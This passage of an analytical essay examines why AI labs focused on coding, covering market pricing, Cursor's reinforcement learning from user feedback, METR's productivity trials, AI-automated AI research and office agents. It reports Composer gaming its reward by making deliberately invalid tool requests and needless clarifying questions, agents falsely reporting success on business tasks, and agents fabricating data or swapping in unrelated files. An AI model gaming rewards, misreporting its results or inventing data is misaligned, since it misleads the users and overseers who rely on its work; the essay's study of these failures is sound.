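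Open-weight models put more lasting pressure on prices, because any hosting company can run them and compete on price. Cursor, one of the two customers Anthropic relied on in 2025, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Customers also save money by choosing cheaper Anthropic models. In July 2026 the expensive Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of the Anthropic spending that Ramp tracks, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8.

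Cheaper models weaken the claim that employers will pay any price for the best coding model, but they needn't shrink the coding market. Lorica argues that when software becomes cheaper to make, companies may build more of it, whereas faster processing of insurance claims may leave less work to do. If he is right, labs can cut coding prices and recover much of the lost income through extra usage, which is harder in fields with a fixed amount of work. Lorica also warns that programmers have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, so their spending is a poor guide to what accountants or lawyers will pay.

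## The explanation from fast adoption and feedback

A third explanation starts from programmers' unusual enthusiasm for AI, which Lorica treats as a reason for caution about revenue. A developer can try a new model on real work the day it is released and go back to the old one by evening. On this view, labs concentrated on coding because developers showed them faster than anyone else what was wrong with a model and whether a change had fixed it.

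Labs could learn from developers in three ways. Customers who switch models reveal which one they prefer. A company can train a model on users' decisions to keep, edit or delete the code the model writes. And lab employees, many of whom write software all day, can find a model's faults before customers do.

### Trying a new model on release day

When Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, Cursor users began asking almost at once whether they had the new version. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet updated, and Claude 3.5 Haiku soon*, one user soon found it in the model menu. Users then posted complaints. One had asked for a new document, but the model kept trying to edit a program file instead, and the user gave up after four or five attempts. Someone replied asking for a report through a menu command that lets users select the failed request and comment on it.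 At least one problem went away when the user switched off a Cursor setting, so not every complaint was about the model.

Toolmakers compare models more carefully. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, says in Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers* that the editor originally defaulted to models from Anthropic's competitors. A few employees then compared the available models using offline tests, their own daily work, and A/B tests, which give different models to different groups of users. The size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead surprised them, and Cursor switched to it quickly. Anthropic published the interview as marketing, but the procedure Truell describes would have favoured any lab with a better model.

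Customers can try a new model quickly, but market share changes more slowly. Anthropic took most of the programming spending on OpenRouter through the autumn of 2025, even though OpenAI had launched the much cheaper GPT-5 that August. Customers seem to switch faster between models from the same lab, since Anthropic's newest models soon bring in most of its revenue. Some of that switching probably happens because the default model changes.

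Even when use jumps suddenly, a lab may not be able to tell which change caused it. Gergely Orosz (2026) reported in *How Codex is built* that use of Codex had grown fivefold since the start of January. But OpenAI had released a new model and a desktop app in early February, and interest in all coding agents had surged over the holidays, so any of these could have contributed.

### How Cursor trains on accepted suggestions

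The most detailed published example of training on users' decisions comes from Cursor rather than a frontier lab. Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model behind it handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge number of judgements on its suggestions for free.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company used them. It wanted to show fewer unwanted suggestions, which distract people as they type. GitHub Copilot had earlier used a separate small model to estimate the value of each suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing poor suggestions.

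Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 60% chance earns 0.35 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model scores better by showing nothing. Cursor's real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of edits elsewhere in the code.

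The training program then changes the model in the direction given by the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for what the model did, *R* for the reward, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the model would do it in that state. Rewarded suggestions become more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average has to cover suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it can calculate the next step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

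The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model had made 1,000 suggestions and users had accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 253, while rejections would fall from 750 to 537. The training therefore seems mainly to have taught the model when not to make a suggestion. Programmers will welcome that, but it doesn't mean the model writes better code.

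A rejection can also mean several things. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open version of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected whenever the user makes a different edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The training data can therefore include rejections from programmers who only stopped to answer the phone.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

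Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its own model for coding agents. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that artificial training environments can imitate a programmer's computer very well, but the programmer who gives the instructions and decides what to keep is much harder to imitate.

Each cycle takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests on the new version. If nothing has become significantly worse, it releases that version and starts again. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

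These gains are modest, but they concern something that test suites miss. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests. With feedback from users, a patch that a programmer deletes the next day counts against the model even if it worked. Chatbot makers have far more users and can also count annoyed replies, but they have no good equivalent of an edit that stays in the codebase. When a chatbot gives advice about a rash or a cover letter, the company rarely learns what happened next.

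Live feedback also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor originally threw away examples in which the model made an invalid tool request, so Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies that contained edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live use because users complain when they don't get what they wanted. That is true of invalid tool requests, but unnecessary questions could annoy users for weeks before anyone noticed a pattern.

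Most of Composer's ability probably comes from sources other than user feedback. Cursor built both Composer 2 and 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and attributes the improvement in version 2.5 to a larger training run, harder artificial environments and new learning methods. Much of the training relied on automatic checks, and user feedback refined the result.

### What the labs may train on

When a Cursor user rejects code written by Claude, Cursor can record the decision, but Anthropic's terms greatly restrict how Anthropic can use its side of the exchange. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions, if the user allows it. Anthropic keeps this data for five years instead of 30 days and lists coding among the skills the data should improve.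 The policy exempts business, government and education plans, as well as everything sent through the API, which is how Cursor and other toolmakers use Claude.

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on people's conversations only if they had turned the setting on. After that, it could train on them unless they turned the setting off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Its competitors were already training on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. *Anthropic users face a new choice*, a news report, adds that OpenAI protects business customers' data in a similar way.

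These dates make it unlikely that Claude's lead in 2024 came from data on which code users accepted or rejected. Anthropic had no coding agent of its own then and, by default, didn't train on users' conversations. Even now, it can't train on most of the work it is paid for, because most of its revenue comes from usage charges, largely to businesses and API customers.

Labs can still learn from complaints without training on anyone's code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu told Willison (2026) that her colleagues rank the problems users report and build a test for each. Users dislike it when Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or when it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue. Checking whether the code runs wouldn't reveal either problem.

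### How Claude Code spread inside Anthropic

Claude Code began as a side project of Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview, he recalled that his first version ran in a terminal and commented on the music he was playing. It became useful once he let it run commands and write code. He gave it to his immediate colleagues, who all started using it every day, and then to every engineer and researcher at the company. The team decided to offer it to the public because the chart of daily users was "vertical" for days.

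Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was surprised too. Cherny told Bloomberg that Amodei had asked him if he was forcing engineers to use it (*The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut*, 2026).

After the launch, employees remained the first testers. Orosz's *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that a team of about a dozen engineers made 60 to 100 internal releases a day, and that everyone at Anthropic used the internal version. By July 2026 the team had a formal rule for releasing features. Wu told Willison that a new feature goes first to employees and a few outspoken early customers, and reaches the public only if enough of them keep using it.

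Coding's clearest advantage over other work is that a lab employs hundreds of people who write software for a living and can tell within hours that an update has made things worse. It employs few people who draft contracts all day and hardly any who teach children. Cursor relied on its staff in the same way. In a talk published by AI Engineer, one of its researchers said the company had wanted a version of Composer that its own developers would use every day.

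Anthropic's employees are unusual customers, however, because they use Claude Code for free. By the time of the Latent Space interview, some had used more than $1,000 worth in a day, while the average outside user spent about $6, so they were unlikely to notice the problem that Uber complained about in 2026. Internal use also doesn't explain why Anthropic was ahead, because OpenAI's staff were enthusiastic about their own agent too. Sam Altman called the Codex desktop app the company's most loved internal product.

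### METR's 2025 trial

Developers' feedback helps a lab only if they can tell whether a model is helping them. METR tested this in early 2025 and found that developers believed AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had actually slowed it down.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their ordinary work on open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the typical project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long they would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and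 most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured the proportional change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1,$$

and found that *S* was 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time. After finishing, they thought it had saved 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119, and they came away believing that AI had cut it to 80. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

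The raw times differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted less than 44% of that output, and most said they had to make major changes to clean it up. Becker and colleagues think the developers' overoptimism and their deep knowledge of their own projects, which left AI little to add, both contributed to the slowdown.

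The result applies to experts working on mature code they know well, and the paper warns against extending it to beginners or new projects. It is also weaker evidence about model rankings than it may seem, because a developer can know that one model writes worse code than another without knowing whether either saves time. The developers in the study misjudged how much time AI saved overall, but they still rejected more than half of the code it wrote, and Cursor trains on decisions like these.

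Developers can still prefer a tool that doesn't make them faster. Some developers in the trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. A lab that judges its models by how many users stay could end up with a tool that developers like but that slows them down. This may not matter much to a company that sells subscriptions, at least until its customers start measuring output.

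### Why METR changed its experiment

METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the method no longer gave a reliable answer. The table shows their results up to then, with negative numbers indicating less time.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
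|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. But the sample had a serious bias. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Some also ran agents on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long each took.

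These problems mostly hide the cases where AI helps most, so the true saving was probably larger than measured. Becker and colleagues believe that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but call their data very weak evidence for how much. METR was bolder in its own summary that month, saying the data suggested "material acceleration" from newer models, but the more cautious version fits the figures better.

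People report much larger gains when asked directly. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

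The newest of these studies, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), may be the most relevant for a lab choosing between models. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them all to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Developers could plausibly notice a difference that large, even if they are poor judges of how they would do without AI.

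### Faults that appear after the code is accepted

Often, one person accepts a piece of code and another discovers what is wrong with it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of work at 718 companies, including code changes and calendar entries. After companies adopted coding agents, programmers produced more, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A reward based on the first programmer's decision whether to accept the code doesn't account for the time reviewers spend on it.

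Fast feedback lets a lab learn whether programmers like its model much sooner than anyone can learn whether the resulting programs were worth writing. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Mert Demirer and two co-authors found that developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more releases, but downloads and reviews did not rise correspondingly.

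### Losing customers as quickly as winning them

Developers can use a menu to switch to a better model in seconds, and they can drop it just as quickly. This seems to count against the idea that easy adoption drew labs to coding, because a lead is worth less if it lasts only until the next release.

Cursor, once among Anthropic's biggest customers, has gone beyond switching between suppliers and now offers its own model, Composer. In tests summarised in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings. A task cost an average of $0.44 with Composer's fast mode, against $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Claude Code. Cursor built Composer by specialising an open-weight model for the way its customers work. Anthropic's models had helped Cursor attract many of those customers, but Anthropic's terms did not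 allow it to train the next Claude on their requests.

This gives a lab a good reason to sell its own coding agent, which brings it closer to the people using its model and makes it less dependent on toolmakers. It is a weaker reason to avoid coding. When customers can leave at any time, a lab profits less from each lead, but it also loses them if it stops improving, and a lab that has fallen behind can hope to win them back with its next model. OpenAI roughly managed such a recovery with Codex in the first half of 2026.

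## The explanation from automating AI research

The fourth explanation is that labs put coding first because a model that codes well can help build its successor. On this view, they would have done so even if programmers had paid no more than other customers. In Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding*, Mark Sullivan argues that revenue may not be the labs' main motive, because they hope to build agents good enough to improve the code behind the models.

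A lab would have good reason to want better coding models even if they only helped its researchers finish a year's work in nine months. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, the most extreme form of automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without human help.

### The argument in steps

1. Researchers build AI models largely by writing and running code. (Empirical.)
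2. A model that improves at ordinary programming also improves at the programming that AI research requires. (Empirical.)
3. Faster coding makes research as a whole faster. (Empirical.)
4. Faster research produces better models sooner, and those models code better still. (Empirical.)
5. A lab that falls behind in this cycle will struggle to catch up. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
6. A lab should put its effort where it most helps its future models, even at some cost to present sales. (A judgement about priorities.)

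If all six claims are true, a lab has reason to care more about coding than about drafting contracts or lesson plans. Showing that labs acted for that reason would take separate evidence.

There is good support for the claim that AI research is largely code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as designing improvements, writing tests for models, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, catching bugs during training and adding successful ideas to a main training run. Most of that work is software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

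Anthropic also gives an example of ordinary programming skill being useful in AI research. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of its training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. However, Anthropic chose the example, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds.

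The claim that better models will keep speeding up research is less certain, because each advance may be harder to find than the last. Anthropic accepts that progress could flatten out but considers this unlikely.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows similar reasoning. Its fictional American lab concentrates on models that speed up AI research, because the more of that research it automates, the faster it can pull ahead of its rivals. A superhuman coder is an early milestone in the scenario. A superhuman AI researcher, which must also be good at choosing experiments, comes later.

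### OpenAI's two deadlines

In late October 2025 Sam Altman announced dates for automating research at OpenAI. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and later a system that could handle entire research projects by itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as the date for the second system, according to The Information. The Information also called an automated researcher a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

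About six months before the first deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that OpenAI had refocused all its research on this goal. Around the same time, Fidji Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers. OpenAI therefore had two reasons to improve its coding models that spring, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

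On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built its automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

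OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal. It hopes automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and help with safety research. But it also said that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue.

### Anthropic's essay and share filing

In Anthropic's June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the history of the company's work into stages. Employees wrote everything by hand until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now hand over hours of work at a time. The last stage, which has no date, is "closing the loop", in which agents would build and train models themselves. Favaro and Clark write that this stage isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. They think it's more likely that AI will do most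 of the development work while people choose the direction.

In its October filing, Anthropic presented the same trend as a risk to investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research", including safety research. A model with aims its makers didn't intend could therefore damage that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models.

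Anthropic then revised its account twice in about two weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. The changes concern a threshold in the company's safety policy, which Anthropic meets if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before.

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
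- On 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

Anthropic has kept some of the forecasts behind this decision private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. Its belief that progress has sped up has some independent support, since most of the METR staff who examined its internal data thought the pace had probably doubled on well-specified tasks, according to Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*

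Mowshowitz goes further, reading the original filing as a business plan that depends on AI fully automating its own improvement. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The passages that Nolan and Zinner quote are warnings, and they support only the weaker conclusion that Anthropic already relies on AI for research and expects to rely on it more. A company can say that without staking its business on full self-improvement.

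凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic also stated in the amended filing that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. This counts against Mowshowitz's reading if "closing the loop" means removing people altogether, but his reading is plausible if the phrase means using each Claude to build the next one faster, with people in charge.

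### Why faster coding may not be enough

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 60 of them spent on coding. A model that makes the coding ten times as fast cuts those 60 hours to 6. The other 40 hours don't change, so the project now takes 46 hours and the overall speed-up is 100/46, or about 2.2. In general, if *p* is the share of the work that AI accelerates and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

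$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a faster component would speed up a whole computer. As *s* grows, $p/s$ shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never pass $1/(1-p)$. With *p* at 0.6, the speed-up is at most 2.5 times, however good the coding model becomes.

| Share of work accelerated | That share 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Upper limit |
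|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

These percentages are only illustrations. If coding is 60% of the work and already ten times as fast, making it a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up from 2.2 to just under 2.5. Extending the original tenfold gain to another 10% of the work raises it to 2.7. A lab that wants faster research therefore soon gains more from a model that can do other parts of the work than from one that is better at coding.

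OpenAI's researchers seem to be moving in this direction. The company sorted the output of their agents using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which covers deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing, and communicating the results. Code was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output.

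Anthropic has already run into the limit that Amdahl's law describes. Once Claude was producing more code, human review became a new bottleneck. The company now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase, which speeds up part of the review.

Choosing what to investigate may be harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which an employee had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the employee's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the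 time. Claude seems to be getting better at suggesting what to do when research has gone off course, but the test gives little reason to think it could replace a good researcher's judgement.

Favaro and Clark reply that AI research seldom depends on brilliant ideas. Major new designs arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If Favaro and Clark are right, models can speed up a large share of the work without good judgement of their own. The speed of research would still depend on the people who remain, but each could direct far more work.

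### How cheap code changes the experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, only faster. When code becomes cheap, though, they may choose different experiments.

Before AI, an experiment that needed 6 hours of coding and 4 hours of thought took 10 hours. One that needed 27 hours of coding and 3 of thought took 30, so a researcher might never have run it. With coding ten times as fast, they take 4.6 and 5.7 hours. The second experiment used to take three times as long as the first and now takes only about a quarter longer. Researchers will sensibly run more experiments like the second, so in the formula a rise in *s* also raises *p*, the share of their work that AI accelerates.

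In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

The company probably gained less than four years of useful research, because if the fixes had been worth four years of an engineer's time, it would probably have paid for them already. The same applies to new experiments. Researchers tend to run the most promising ones first, so the extra experiments they can run when coding takes less work tend to be less valuable. Counting the hours that people would have needed therefore overstates the gain, while the formula with its original *p* understates it. This is consistent with METR's survey in early 2026, in which technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in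 the value of their work.

Every extra experiment also uses computing power, and making code easier to write doesn't supply it. OpenAI expects chips to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It found that its researchers were each running more experiments, but it also had much more computing power than before, so it couldn't credit the increase to agents alone. Better code can help by making training programs more efficient. Anthropic tests each new Claude on this skill, though only with a small model, and it warns against treating the results as real-world training speed-ups.

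### Investors and staff

Labs also have reasons to talk about self-improvement that are unrelated to how they choose their research. Scientific American noted that Anthropic published its June essay, which said the world should have the option of pausing AI development, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". When OpenAI published its September report, Willison suggested that self-improvement had become the company's new AGI, the human-level AI that labs had long promised.

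Investors are interested in the idea. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing it, raised $650 million, and another, Inherent, raised $50 million, according to The Information. The evidence about recruitment is weaker. OpenAI sponsored a conference on self-improvement that drew researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI could have met potential hires there, but that may not have been the conference's purpose.

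The way Anthropic handled its safety threshold doesn't look much like advertising. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, only the change in the amended filing. Meeting the threshold brings extra work, because the policy calls for recording critical development activity and searching it for threats from people and AI systems. Investors can also sue over false statements in such a filing, although a forecast is harder to prove false than a sales figure. But investors read amended filings closely, so the news would have reached the people most likely to care.

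OpenAI's use of its own agents is better evidence than its deadlines. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices outside developers pay, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The real cost to OpenAI is probably lower, but the company is giving its researchers capacity it could otherwise have sold.

A lab can use a strong coding model in its own research without selling it. Anthropic's research staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, before the company announced the model and, citing security, declined to release it to the public. If labs wanted coding models only for research, they could keep all of them internal. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents and compete for customers, probably in part because the revenue helps pay for their research.

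## The explanation from code as a tool for all computer work

The fifth explanation is that a lab with a good coding agent already has most of what it needs to sell an agent to accountants, recruiters and lawyers. These people work mainly in software, and code can operate software. On this view, programmers were only the first customers for a product that could serve nearly everyone with a desk job. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) estimates that roughly 72 million Americans, more than 40% of the workforce, work primarily with information.

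Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex at OpenAI, made this argument to Kahn in February 2026. He said an agent consists of a model and a harness that lets it access and change a user's files, and that "there's very little that is specific to coding." He said Codex's core training teaches the model to follow instructions, make sense of large amounts of data, find the context it needs and decide what to do next. Because code can run other programs, the same agent can analyse a spreadsheet or build a financial model from figures in separate documents. But Sottiaux said OpenAI first had to make the agent safe for people without technical skills.

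A coding agent also saves a lab from building a separate tool for every job. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) describe a banking agent with four ready-made tools for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. That agent can't do anything its developers didn't build a tool for, whereas a coding agent writes a new script whenever it needs one. In an earlier experiment they cite, an agent that acted by running Python scripts had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that filled in predefined requests.

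### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) says the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but they quickly began using it for almost everything else. In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which runs on the same foundations as Claude Code and lets Claude read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic suggested using it to sort downloads, turn screenshots into an expense spreadsheet, or draft a report from scattered notes.

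In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog posts were closest to ready. Cowork ran a command that listed the drafts he had changed in the past 90 days, found 46, and searched his website 44 times to see which had already appeared there. It recommended three, and Willison was pleased with the answer, although one had already been published elsewhere. He concluded that Cowork was essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a protected workspace already set up.

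Anthropic used programmers' trust as a selling point. When asked about careless AI output that colleagues have to clean up, the company told Axios that engineers wouldn't rely on the same architecture if its work needed constant correction (*Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because engineers have test suites that catch many mistakes, and most people who make spreadsheets and reports don't.

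OpenAI followed a similar path. In June it released six sets of Codex plugins for particular jobs, connecting the agent to 62 business applications, according to The Next Web. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, a ChatGPT agent that uses Codex technology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reports that the agent cut the company's own month-end accounting and forecasting from days to hours.

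### A financial model from scattered documents

Suppose an analyst gives a coding agent a folder with three annual reports, a spreadsheet of monthly sales and some old emails, and asks for a five-year forecast. The agent would probably start the way it does when fixing a bug, by listing the files and opening a few. It would then write a script that extracts sales and costs from each document and records where every figure came from.

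Next the agent checks the totals. The monthly sales for 2025 add up to $11.6 million, but the total in the annual report is $12.4 million. The agent searches the folder again and finds that the spreadsheet stops in November and that December's $0.8 million is in an email. It adds the missing month and reruns the script, and the totals match. A second script builds the forecast as a spreadsheet with working formulas, so the analyst can change an assumption and see the result. The agent then opens the finished file and corrects any errors it finds.

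The agent needs the same skills here as it does to repair software. It has to plan, use tools, notice that a result is wrong and try something else. Choosing a growth rate is a different kind of problem. If sales grow by 3% a year, they reach about $14.4 million after five years, and at 10% they reach about $20.0 million. The arithmetic is correct in both spreadsheets. The better choice depends on whether the client wants to know if it can safely repay a loan or is setting a target for its sales staff. The folder may contain nothing about that, so a good analyst would ask.

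### A test in business software

Ivanov and his co-authors, who work at Agentic Labs, tested how far these skills carry over. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, and their only tool was for running commands. They received login details and brief examples of five kinds of record, and had to work out the rest of the system themselves.

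On ten easy jobs, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent running on Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Sonnet's, but it made more mistakes in the code that sent instructions to Odoo and scored lower overall. Better coding would therefore have improved GPT-5's office work, as the explanation predicts.

Performance broke down on jobs with many decisions and constraints, some of which people would also find hard without a computer. The mistakes had little to do with writing code that runs:

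- An agent told to buy only from American suppliers looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in company names, though the records included each supplier's country.
- An agent assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge. It found no fridge in the system and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.
- An agent ignored a rule that an employee's days off had to be consecutive.

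The agents almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues point out that an order from the wrong country doesn't produce an error message, as faulty code does. They suspect that training on code makes the problem worse by teaching models to treat a script that runs as a success. If so, the automatic checks that make models good programmers also make them overconfident in work without such checks.

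### Results on office tasks

Agents write code even for work that people do by eye. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 professionals with four agent systems on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents could click and type like a person, but they wrote programs for nearly everything, including the design tasks. They finished at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some made up data to produce a plausible result. When agents couldn't read a file the user had supplied, they sometimes used a different one they found online.

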